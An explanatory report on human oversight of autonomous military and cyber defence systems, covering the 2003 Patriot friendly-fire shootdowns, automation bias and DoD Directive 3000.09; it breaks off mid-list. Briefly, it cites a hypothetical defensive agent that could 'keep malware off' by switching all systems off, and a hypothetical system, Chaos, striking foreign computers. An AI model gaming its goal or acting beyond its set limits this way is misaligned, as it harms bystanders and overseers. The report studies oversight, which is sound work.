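# Oversight of autonomous cybersecurity and military defence systems: gaps in current regulation

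## What autonomous defensive systems are and how they are overseen

An autonomous defensive system detects an attack and acts against it without a person approving each act. Navies and armies use such systems to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Companies, hospitals and government agencies use them to block malicious traffic, repair vulnerable software and isolate infected computers. The weapons and the software raise similar problems of control, but governments have mostly treated them separately. The legal scholar Haataja (2024) observed in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that states discuss autonomous weapons in one set of international meetings and conduct in cyberspace in another, and that the cyber meetings have largely ignored autonomy.

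A ship's close-in gun, such as the Phalanx, is the clearest military example. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, in 1980 to shoot at missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it automatically searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks for a kill. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at these targets, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 20 seconds.

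The civilian example is software that disconnects an infected computer from a network. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a simple version that treats every computer as either infected or clean and can take only a few actions, such as isolating or cleaning a machine. More capable versions, called cyber defence agents, use AI to investigate and counter attacks, choosing and carrying out their own steps.

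Autonomy in this sense does not require AI. Many firewalls, which admit or block traffic by fixed rules, qualify. Haataja treats autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before they switch the system on, rather than continuously while it runs. Autonomy also comes in degrees. Phalanx engages missiles automatically, but the current version also has a mode for use against small boats and helicopters that keeps an operator in charge.

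### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for oversight describe a person's place in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without a person approving or supervising it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is called operator-supervised if its operator can watch it and stop an engagement.

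These labels describe a person's formal position, which is a poor guide to how much that person controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on US policy classes some "fire and forget" missiles as in the loop because a person chose the target, even though the missile then completes the attack by itself. A person on the loop may have only two seconds to stop the system.

A person can also approve a change without really checking it. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, compares this to a Microsoft programme that the news organisation ProPublica reported on in 2025. Microsoft had engineers in China maintaining US government cloud systems. Because Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, the company hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes for them. The escorts often did not understand what they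 were entering, and few of the changes received any real check.

The essay presents this as a dilemma for AI. A reviewer who redoes the machine's analysis loses most of the speed that justified using the machine, while one who does not can only check whether the answer looks roughly right. That check has some value because people catch obvious errors that software misses. But it becomes less reliable under pressure, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Judging a claim of human control therefore requires knowing how much time the person had, what they could see apart from the machine's conclusion, and whether they could still stop the action.

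### How much time a person has

For a ship under missile attack, simple geometry gives a fair estimate of the time. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot detect a missile flying just above the waves until the missile comes over the horizon. The distance to the radar horizon is

$$R = \sqrt{2kR_e h_a} + \sqrt{2kR_e h_m}$$

where $R_e$ is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), $k$ is a correction of 4/3 for the way the atmosphere normally bends radar beams downward, and $h_a$ and $h_m$ are the heights of the antenna and the missile. An antenna at 16 m and a missile at 5 m give 16.5 + 9.2 = 25.7 km. A taller mast helps less than one might expect. In a worked example from RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the radar horizon for a surface-based radar*, an antenna at 30 m detects the same missile at 31.8 km.

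The Exocet missiles that struck the frigate USS Stark in 1987 took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, according to the naval website Station HYPO. That is about 310 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. A missile crosses the 25.7 km in 83 seconds at that speed, and in 37 seconds at Mach 2, about 686 metres a second.

The crew does not have all of that time for a decision. The ship's equipment must first confirm the detection and prepare a launch, for which Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, allow 10 seconds in a worked example. Then the interceptor has to fly out. For the Sea Sparrow, long a standard ship-defence missile in NATO, the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists a best interception range of 1.5 to 6.5 km and a flight time of 6 to 25 seconds. Subtracting both leaves the time in which a person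 could deliberate:

| | Subsonic missile (310 m/s) | Mach 2 missile (686 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 83 s | 37 s |
| Time from horizon to a point 6.5 km from the ship | 62 s | 28 s |
| Left after 10 s reaction and 25 s interceptor flight | 27 s | none (7 s too late) |
| Time from horizon to a point 1.5 km from the ship | 78 s | 35 s |
| Left after 10 s reaction and 6 s interceptor flight | 62 s | 19 s |

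A trained crew has time to make a real, if hurried, decision about the subsonic missile, but even instant approval comes too late to intercept the faster one at 6.5 km. Waiting until the last useful moment to fire frees 19 seconds, but if that shot misses, the missile reaches the ship about two seconds later.

These figures are favourable to the crew because they assume a single missile that the radar detects as soon as it clears the horizon. Ousborne warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) that radar clutter near a coast shortens the detection range, and that missile makers were advertising ways to make several missiles arrive almost together.

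Close-in guns have even less time to respond. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun of the same type as Phalanx, reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill against a Mach 2 missile (Seaforces Online, *Goalkeeper CIWS*). If an operator spent five seconds reading a display and confirming, the response would take nearly twice as long and the missile would come 3.4 km closer. Navies bought these guns to avoid this kind of delay. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes their automated responses as faster than human reactions.

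The times vary far more on computer networks, which have no horizon. The common measure is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than the year before, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The company is already abandoning the measure. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reported in November that CrowdStrike's chief executive now calls the 27-second case "human speed with better tools". In one campaign that CrowdStrike traced, against healthcare organisations in Argentina, an attacker's AI agent switched tactics 29 seconds after its path was blocked. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse) from the server that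 controls access to the network.

CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so its conclusions call for some caution. Its average also leaves more time for people to act than the record does. Twenty-nine minutes is ample for an analyst to approve the isolation of one laptop, but often no analyst is at work. When attackers used AI agents against the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, in September 2026, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Its volunteers had to assemble in person. Physics limits the time available to respond on a warship, but in an ordinary organisation staffing matters as much as the speed of the attack. Automatic isolation partly compensates when staff are unavailable.

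### Oversight before, during and after

People can oversee an autonomous defensive system at three stages. Before activation, they test it, decide whether to approve it, and fix pre-set limits on its targets, places, times and kinds of action. A limit might restrict a ship's gun to firing at fast objects approaching the ship, or list computers that security software must never disconnect. The deployer is the organisation or commander that puts the system into use and sets these limits. During operation, people monitor the system and can veto particular acts or shut it down. The Sea Sparrow's fire control, for example, runs automatically, and its crew is there only to intervene. Afterwards, investigators use logs to reconstruct what happened, and courts, regulators or commanders decide who is accountable.

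Supervision during operation is less effective when a system must act quickly. If a crew has no time to assess a target, a right of veto adds little protection, and any judgement about whether to fire has to be made earlier. Ousborne drew this conclusion for warships more than thirty years ago, arguing that crews should manage their weapons through doctrine set in advance rather than try to react to each threat in real time. Gilbert + Tobin point out that in security software, a defence loses its speed advantage over the attack as soon as it needs a person's approval.

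Limits fixed in advance cover only what somebody foresaw. Gilbert + Tobin give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it could achieve by switching them all off. Testing should expose such an obvious mistake, but subtler ones are harder to find in systems built on neural networks, whose outputs, Haataja notes, can surprise even their designers.

Review after the fact therefore also becomes more important. If no person approved an act, investigators cannot ask anyone what they saw and why they agreed, so the logs may be the only record. Poor logs make the deployer's choices almost impossible to examine. The prospect of liability also gives developers and deployers a reason to set careful limits in advance. The Cipher Brief essay argues that responsibility should shift from the operator to those who built, tested and authorised the system. Where that shift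 fails, there is a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly answerable for the harm.

Later review helps when an administrator can undo the act, for example by reconnecting a laptop, but it is of little use after an irreversible act such as a missile strike on an airliner. The essay therefore argues for rules that separate reversible acts from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones, instead of a single requirement for a human in the loop.

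Supervision during operation still has some value, because an operator who is too slow to stop the first wrong act may prevent the second by switching the system off. Columbus lists "agent revocation time", how quickly a security team can shut down its own AI agents, among the measures that could replace breakout time.

Any such system raises three questions: who set its limits, who could intervene while it ran, and who answered for the result. These questions apply as much to a faulty software update as to a missile battery that fires on a friendly aircraft. The test for a law or treaty proposal is whether it obliges anyone in particular to set limits, be able to intervene, and answer for the result.

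### Why "defensive" does not mean safe

A defensive system can still harm bystanders, because "defensive" describes only the deployer's aim. Ousborne noted that the coastal waters where ships most need fast defences are also full of commercial aircraft and merchant shipping, which makes it harder to tell hostile objects from neutral and friendly ones. If the system misidentifies an airliner as a missile, a shot intended to save the crew kills bystanders.

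Software can do the same kind of damage less visibly. Isolating an infected computer protects the rest of the network, but it can harm patients if that computer runs a hospital's laboratory. Gilbert + Tobin adds that agents may overreact to imagined threats or cause harm beyond the network they defend. Building defensive agents may also be dangerous, because developers train them against offensive agents that a thief could steal and use as weapons. According to a technical report that the firm discusses, it is unclear whether developers can build defensive agents without building offensive ones.

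The most serious risks come from active cyber defence, which acts on computers outside the defender's own network, for instance to disable an attacker's server. Haataja describes a hypothetical system called Chaos, which state A uses to protect its government networks. When state B attacks and blocking the traffic fails, Chaos strikes back at computers in state B. If Chaos only traces the source of the attack, few states would call that a breach of B's sovereignty. If it disrupts B's systems, a breach becomes more likely. If it causes significant physical damage, whether or not A intended it, A has probably used force unlawfully unless it can show self-defence.

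To show self-defence, state A would have to establish that B was responsible, that B's operation was grave enough to count as an armed attack, that nothing short of force would do, and that the response was proportionate. Chaos would have to make all these assessments before striking. Programmers could encode some of the technical thresholds, but Haataja doubts that they could encode the other assessments, since governments decide what counts as an armed attack partly on political and strategic grounds. If Chaos misjudges any of this and state B runs a similar system, the two systems could escalate a conflict before either government knew that it had begun.

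None of this is an argument against firewalls. International law does not prevent a state from running autonomous defences whose effects stay on its own territory, and leaving an attack unanswered also harms people. For software whose effects may spread, Haataja proposes rigorous testing, limits on where it can operate, and a fixed lifetime after which it erases itself.

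## The Patriot missile shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. In both shootdowns, the Patriot crew had the power to hold fire, and the inquiries explain why that did not prevent them.

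### How a battery tracks, classifies and fires

Eighteen countries operate the Patriot system, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch radar screens. The radar tracks each object, and software classifies it by comparing its flight with stored criteria for different threats.

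The battery also sends the object a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted version called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The software treats a missing reply as one sign that the object is hostile. MIT Technology Review explained that the crew see the software's conclusions as icons on a screen. After launch, the interceptor steers itself with its own radar.

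The crew's role before a launch depends on the operating mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which makes it an operator-supervised system. The crew can still abort a missile in flight. But Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, calls automatic mode mostly all-or-none. It gives the crew few points at which to influence how the software conducts an engagement.

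Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more cluttered and ambiguous, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. But intercepting a ballistic missile happens too fast for direct human control, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army became complacent after the war, then reduced both the training and the experience of the crews who had to supervise automatic operation.

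### Three incidents in eleven days

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile struck it at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery queried the track and received no answer. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

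The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know that their aircraft could not be identified as friendly. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

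The F-16 incident came a day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf. After a Patriot radar locked on to the aircraft, the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to a statement by US Central Command in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Its public summary does not give the battery's classification of the F-16 or the state of the aircraft's transponder. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing named the automatic mode as a possible cause, because in that mode the radar can lock on without an operator.

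By then some units had improvised a safeguard. Hawley writes that commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could classify a target and prepare to engage it, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile to its command centre. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported one and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Central Command's investigators found that the matching reports made everyone more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The tactical director at the command centre then ordered the launchers brought to ready. Hawley believes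 the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher meant firing it, and White was killed.

Central Command's summary says only that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, used different sources from Hawley and describes a similar sequence of events. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battery that fired, though he left before the shooting. If both accounts are right, the officer who released the missiles may not have realised that he was doing so, and the improvised safeguard contributed to the mistake.

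It is also uncertain what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor launched against it homed in on the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a mechanism that would reconcile the two accounts. When nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost" ballistic missile track. In that case, even a perfect transponder might not have saved White, because the crew were engaging a track that belonged to no aircraft.

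The crew could have pressed a tab to check whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but Riggs's sources said that the missiles had left before anybody could. About 100 miles further south, the crew of another battery saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's pair change to that of a missile. The officers there had more time, and despite an order to launch, they examined the flight data and held fire.

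### What the inquiries found

Some of the faults were technical. The Ministry of Defence board criticised the criteria that Patriot's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, which made them so broad that an aircraft descending normally towards an airfield matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Defense Science Board task force found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. A Patriot battery was also "very much alone" on the battlefield because it lacked the links to compare its tracks reliably with those of radar aircraft and warships.

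Other causes were procedural. The rules of engagement contained no robust check against firing on a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. The planners of the return routes had not taken account of the Patriots' positions or the reach of their missiles. There was a procedure for aircraft whose transponders had failed, but it depended on the aircrew knowing of the failure. The battery's missing communications and codes were also procedural problems. The British board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a transponder reply.

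The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and had little preparation for recognising false alarms. This mattered in the Tornado's case because the board judged that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting was the safest use of the minute the crew had, but their training encouraged them to fire quickly.

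Both inquiries found crews working with a system set up for a different war. The Defense Science Board accepted that largely automatic operation would be necessary under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A simple calculation shows why that ratio is dangerous. Suppose that Patriot recognises every real missile, and that each friendly flight has a probability $f$ of appearing as a missile. The share of missile symbols that are real is then

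$$\frac{9}{9 + 41{,}000f}$$

If Patriot misclassifies one flight in 1,000, it displays 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so only 18% of the missile symbols are genuine. At one in 10,000, the figure rises to 69%. The calculation leaves out ghost tracks, and Riggs reported hundreds of those. Trusting every symbol is therefore unwise when many friendly aircraft are flying, though it would be sensible during a mass attack.

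The Army had several warnings before the shootings. CBS News reported that a 1996 Pentagon document had described "very high" levels of friendly fire in Patriot tests, and that the problem recurred in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. A battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quoted, but the information did not reach units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Ding notes that operational testers had also identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training.

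Ding blames how the Pentagon bought the software. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, built it in a fixed sequence from requirements to design to testing, so soldiers did not try it until it was too late to change the basic design. This argument explains the known faults better than it explains the ghost tracks, which Ding concedes would have been hard to discover during development. It also gives reason to doubt human supervision as a safeguard, because developers left operators to handle whatever the software did badly and nobody tested early on whether they could.

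### Why people supervise automation badly

After the shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, was not surprised by the shootings. He had written a paper on the human problems of automated air defence in 1992, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything.

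Hawley's explanation starts with how automation changes the operator's job. An operator who fires a weapon by hand is busy and knows what is going on, but one who supervises an automatic weapon mostly waits, and people are poor at staying alert through long periods when nothing unusual happens. Each uneventful day also adds to the operator's confidence in the machine, so checks that once seemed prudent start to look unnecessary. When something goes wrong, the operator must first work out what the system has been doing. That takes time and practice at manual control, which the operator has been losing.

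Automation therefore requires more expertise from operators than the older equipment did, although the Army had assumed it would require less. To know when to overrule Patriot, operators must understand how its software classifies objects and the conditions in which it tends to fail. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its formal mode, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a complex system reliably.

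Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that his team also found automation bias among the crews. Two shootings cannot establish how strong that bias is, because nobody knows what the same crews would have done without the software's advice, but controlled experiments can. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. The Patriot crews made this second kind of error when they accepted a false alarm.

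Experience of a subject offers only partial protection against faulty automated advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the others. The physicians had 75 minutes for the six cases, far longer than any Patriot crew had.

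Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested a task closer to the military one. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study is weak evidence of how soldiers act when they believe a missile is coming at them, because its participants were members of the public looking at pictures. Still, the pattern fits Hawley's complaint about short courses, which may teach a crew enough to trust a system but not when to doubt it.

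### The case for automatic fire

Patriot also defended troops against Iraqi ballistic missiles, as the Army had intended. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements, eight successful and one probably successful, and none of the missiles caused any damage or loss of life. Army commanders quoted by Riggs said the first interception protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A missed interception can kill far more people than a mistaken one. The two mistaken shootings of 2003 killed three people, whereas in 1991, as Ding recounts, a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud through to a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 American soldiers.

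There are reasons not to take the record of nine out of nine at face value. Boese reported in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriots left another six missiles alone because of where they were going to land. That was reasonable, but it means the nine were not all of the missiles fired. The targets were also slower than Scuds and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. The task force still considered them fairly demanding because of their short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads high up. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that Patriots also failed to stop low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles.

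Early claims about Patriot have also proved unreliable. After the 1991 war, the Army said that it had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then lowered its estimate to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) compared these figures with later counts of 9% by Congress's auditors and 2% by the Israeli military. The count for 2003 is better supported because other sensors observed eight of the interceptions. Janes's figures for the Iranian strike on Al-Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 come from a Qatari general, who said that the defenders had stopped 18 of 19 missiles. Central Command credited American and Qatari Patriots with defeating that attack.

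A veto on every shot would weaken missile defence, as the Army found after White's death, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Getting permission from an Air Force controller often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, and Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles for it to stop. Hawley favours a high degree of automation against large salvos, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons similarly exempts operator-supervised systems for local defence from its special approval process.

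People in full control also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's computer had correctly shown it climbing. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the ship's commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Adding a human decision helps only if the person has better information than the machine or uses information better.

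These arguments justify automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but they offer much weaker support for the setting that killed the Tornado's crew. Of the 11 engagements by American Patriots that Hawley counted in Armed Forces Journal, nine were against ballistic missiles and the other two were against the F/A-18 and the Tornado. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles thus produced only one engagement in the whole war, against the friendly Tornado. Narrower criteria, or a requirement for explicit approval of that class of target, would not have prevented any of the nine interceptions. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the software presented it as the kind of threat for which a fast response matters most. More reliable tracking and a faster way for the crew to check a target's speed would have helped more there than requiring another approval.

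### What changed, and who answered

The Army later gave Patriot a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the purpose intended for the standby arrangement, but an order to ready the system no longer causes it to fire. The Army also added oversight to the chain of command for engagements and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British inquiry called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning that covers every type of transponder failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was implementing these recommendations.

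Training changed less. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become substantially longer, that soldiers still moved on before they were proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Friendly fire by air defences has also continued. Abraham (2026) reports in *Iran war* that three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, apparently shot down by Kuwaiti air defences, and that all six crew members survived.

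Central Command found no negligence by the crew in the Tornado case and charged and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, but Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, which Hawley thought was unfair and based on hindsight. None of these findings required the Army or Raytheon to pay anything, and the immunities that protect states and arms makers make a lawsuit difficult.

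Leniency towards the crews is hard to object to, since they had followed their training. White's father, a former military pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold them responsible. But no one else was held responsible either. Developers had set the limits in the software, commanders had chosen the rules of engagement and the automatic mode, and airspace planners had drawn the routes. Hawley's team traced the crews' failings to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, testers, trainers and unit commanders had made years earlier. With so many contributors, no single decision looked like the cause. Ding adds that military boards of inquiry tend not to examine how a system was designed, because the officers who staff them are reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials.

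Only the crews and their command centre could intervene while the system ran. They had a minute in one case and seconds in the other, and most of what they knew came from the software they were supposed to check. They also left a poor record. Riggs found that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White had been working, and soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. The British inquiry had the Tornado's own flight recorder but still took a year, partly because investigators struggled to get American technical data in a usable format, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

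## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

After the shootings of 2003, the Army changed the controls and procedures of one weapon. The Pentagon issued a general policy, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. The latest published revision, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is dated 25 January 2023. The directive is an order from the department's leaders to their own staff. Congress did not enact it, and the leaders can rewrite it. It does not bind other countries' forces or private companies that run security software.

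The directive does not require a "human in the loop". The Pentagon may build and use a weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision, provided that senior officials approve it first. A supervised weapon that defends a base or a ship usually does not need that approval.

### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive classifies a weapon by what it can do once it is switched on. It uses "autonomous" and "operator-supervised" in their usual sense, but adds that a supervised weapon must be designed so the operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank objects, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the missile.

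A "specific" group means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of aircraft. A gun is semi-autonomous when its operator tells it to shoot down the four drones on the screen, but autonomous when the operator tells it to shoot down any drone of that model. Some weapons can work either way, such as Patriot, which has semi-automatic and automatic modes. The directive treats these weapons as autonomous, so a military service cannot avoid the stricter rules by promising to leave the automatic mode off.

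The directive classifies a weapon as operator-supervised based on its design, so the weapon keeps that classification even when its operator is exhausted or looking elsewhere. The directive also doesn't set a minimum time that the operator must have to intervene. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so an operator who takes two seconds to react stops it after 150 rounds. Whether those rounds cause unacceptable damage depends on what lies behind the target.

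### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require that the judgement be made at the moment of firing. Reviewers ask whether people can exercise it both when planning to use the weapon and when using it. A commander who decides to switch on a ship's gun in one stretch of sea for one night may already have exercised all the judgement the directive requires.

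This flexibility makes sense because a crew with 19 seconds to stop a supersonic missile cannot deliberate like a crew with an hour to watch a parked truck. A rule strict enough for the second crew would leave the first crew's ship undefended. But without a threshold, a weapon can hardly fail the test, and two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same gun and both claim to have followed the directive.

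Some of the other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. The directive leaves the commander to set these limits in advance. The controls must also show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform by itself. The standby arrangement improvised in 2003, in which readying a Patriot launcher also fired it, would have failed this requirement.

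The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk. It notes that a weapon could always avoid risk by never firing. This position is reasonable for missile defence, where failing to fire also kills people. It also means that somebody has to decide how many mistaken shots are acceptable, and the directive gives no figure.

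### Testing

The directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers, whether or not the weapon needs senior approval and however the Pentagon buys it. Testers must check how the hardware and software perform against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it with new data.

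The duty to test continues after the first operational tests. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the change has not degraded any critical safety feature. A new operating state, such as a new automatic mode, needs its own tests, directed by the Pentagon's chief operational tester. If engineers change how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need testing again. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests.

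An army can ignore its testers' warnings, as the Patriot shootings showed. Requiring tests does not prevent this unless someone has the authority to refuse to field the weapon.

### The senior review

The senior review gives three officials that authority at two stages. The first review comes before formal development, which for a large programme begins once the early technology work is complete. The second comes before fielding, which means operational use. Fielding includes the operational use of prototypes, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

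| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations of the equipment, doctrine and training have shown that it works |
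| Limits and bystanders | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, and its design accounts for risks to non-targets | Staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Operators and commanders have training that covers the weapon's limitations, and clear controls for switching it off |
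| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The legal check is the American form of weapons review. The officials must also verify that any AI in the weapon complies with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One principle requires that operators be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Suppose officials approve an automatic gun for a desert airfield. Moving it to an airfield beside a city would probably require a new review, and so would adding crewed helicopters to its targets. A minor software correction would not. Cases between these are difficult to judge, especially for AI that engineers retrain often, because many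 small updates can add up to a substantial change even when no single update looks substantial.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials involved in the two stages. The directive sets no time limit on waivers, but they apply only to the senior review, so the weapon must still be tested and checked for legality. The defence act for 2026 added a duty to notify Congress of waivers, which gives legislators a chance to object but does not require their consent. The duty does not cover weapons exempt from senior review, since these never need a waiver.

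### The exemptions

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
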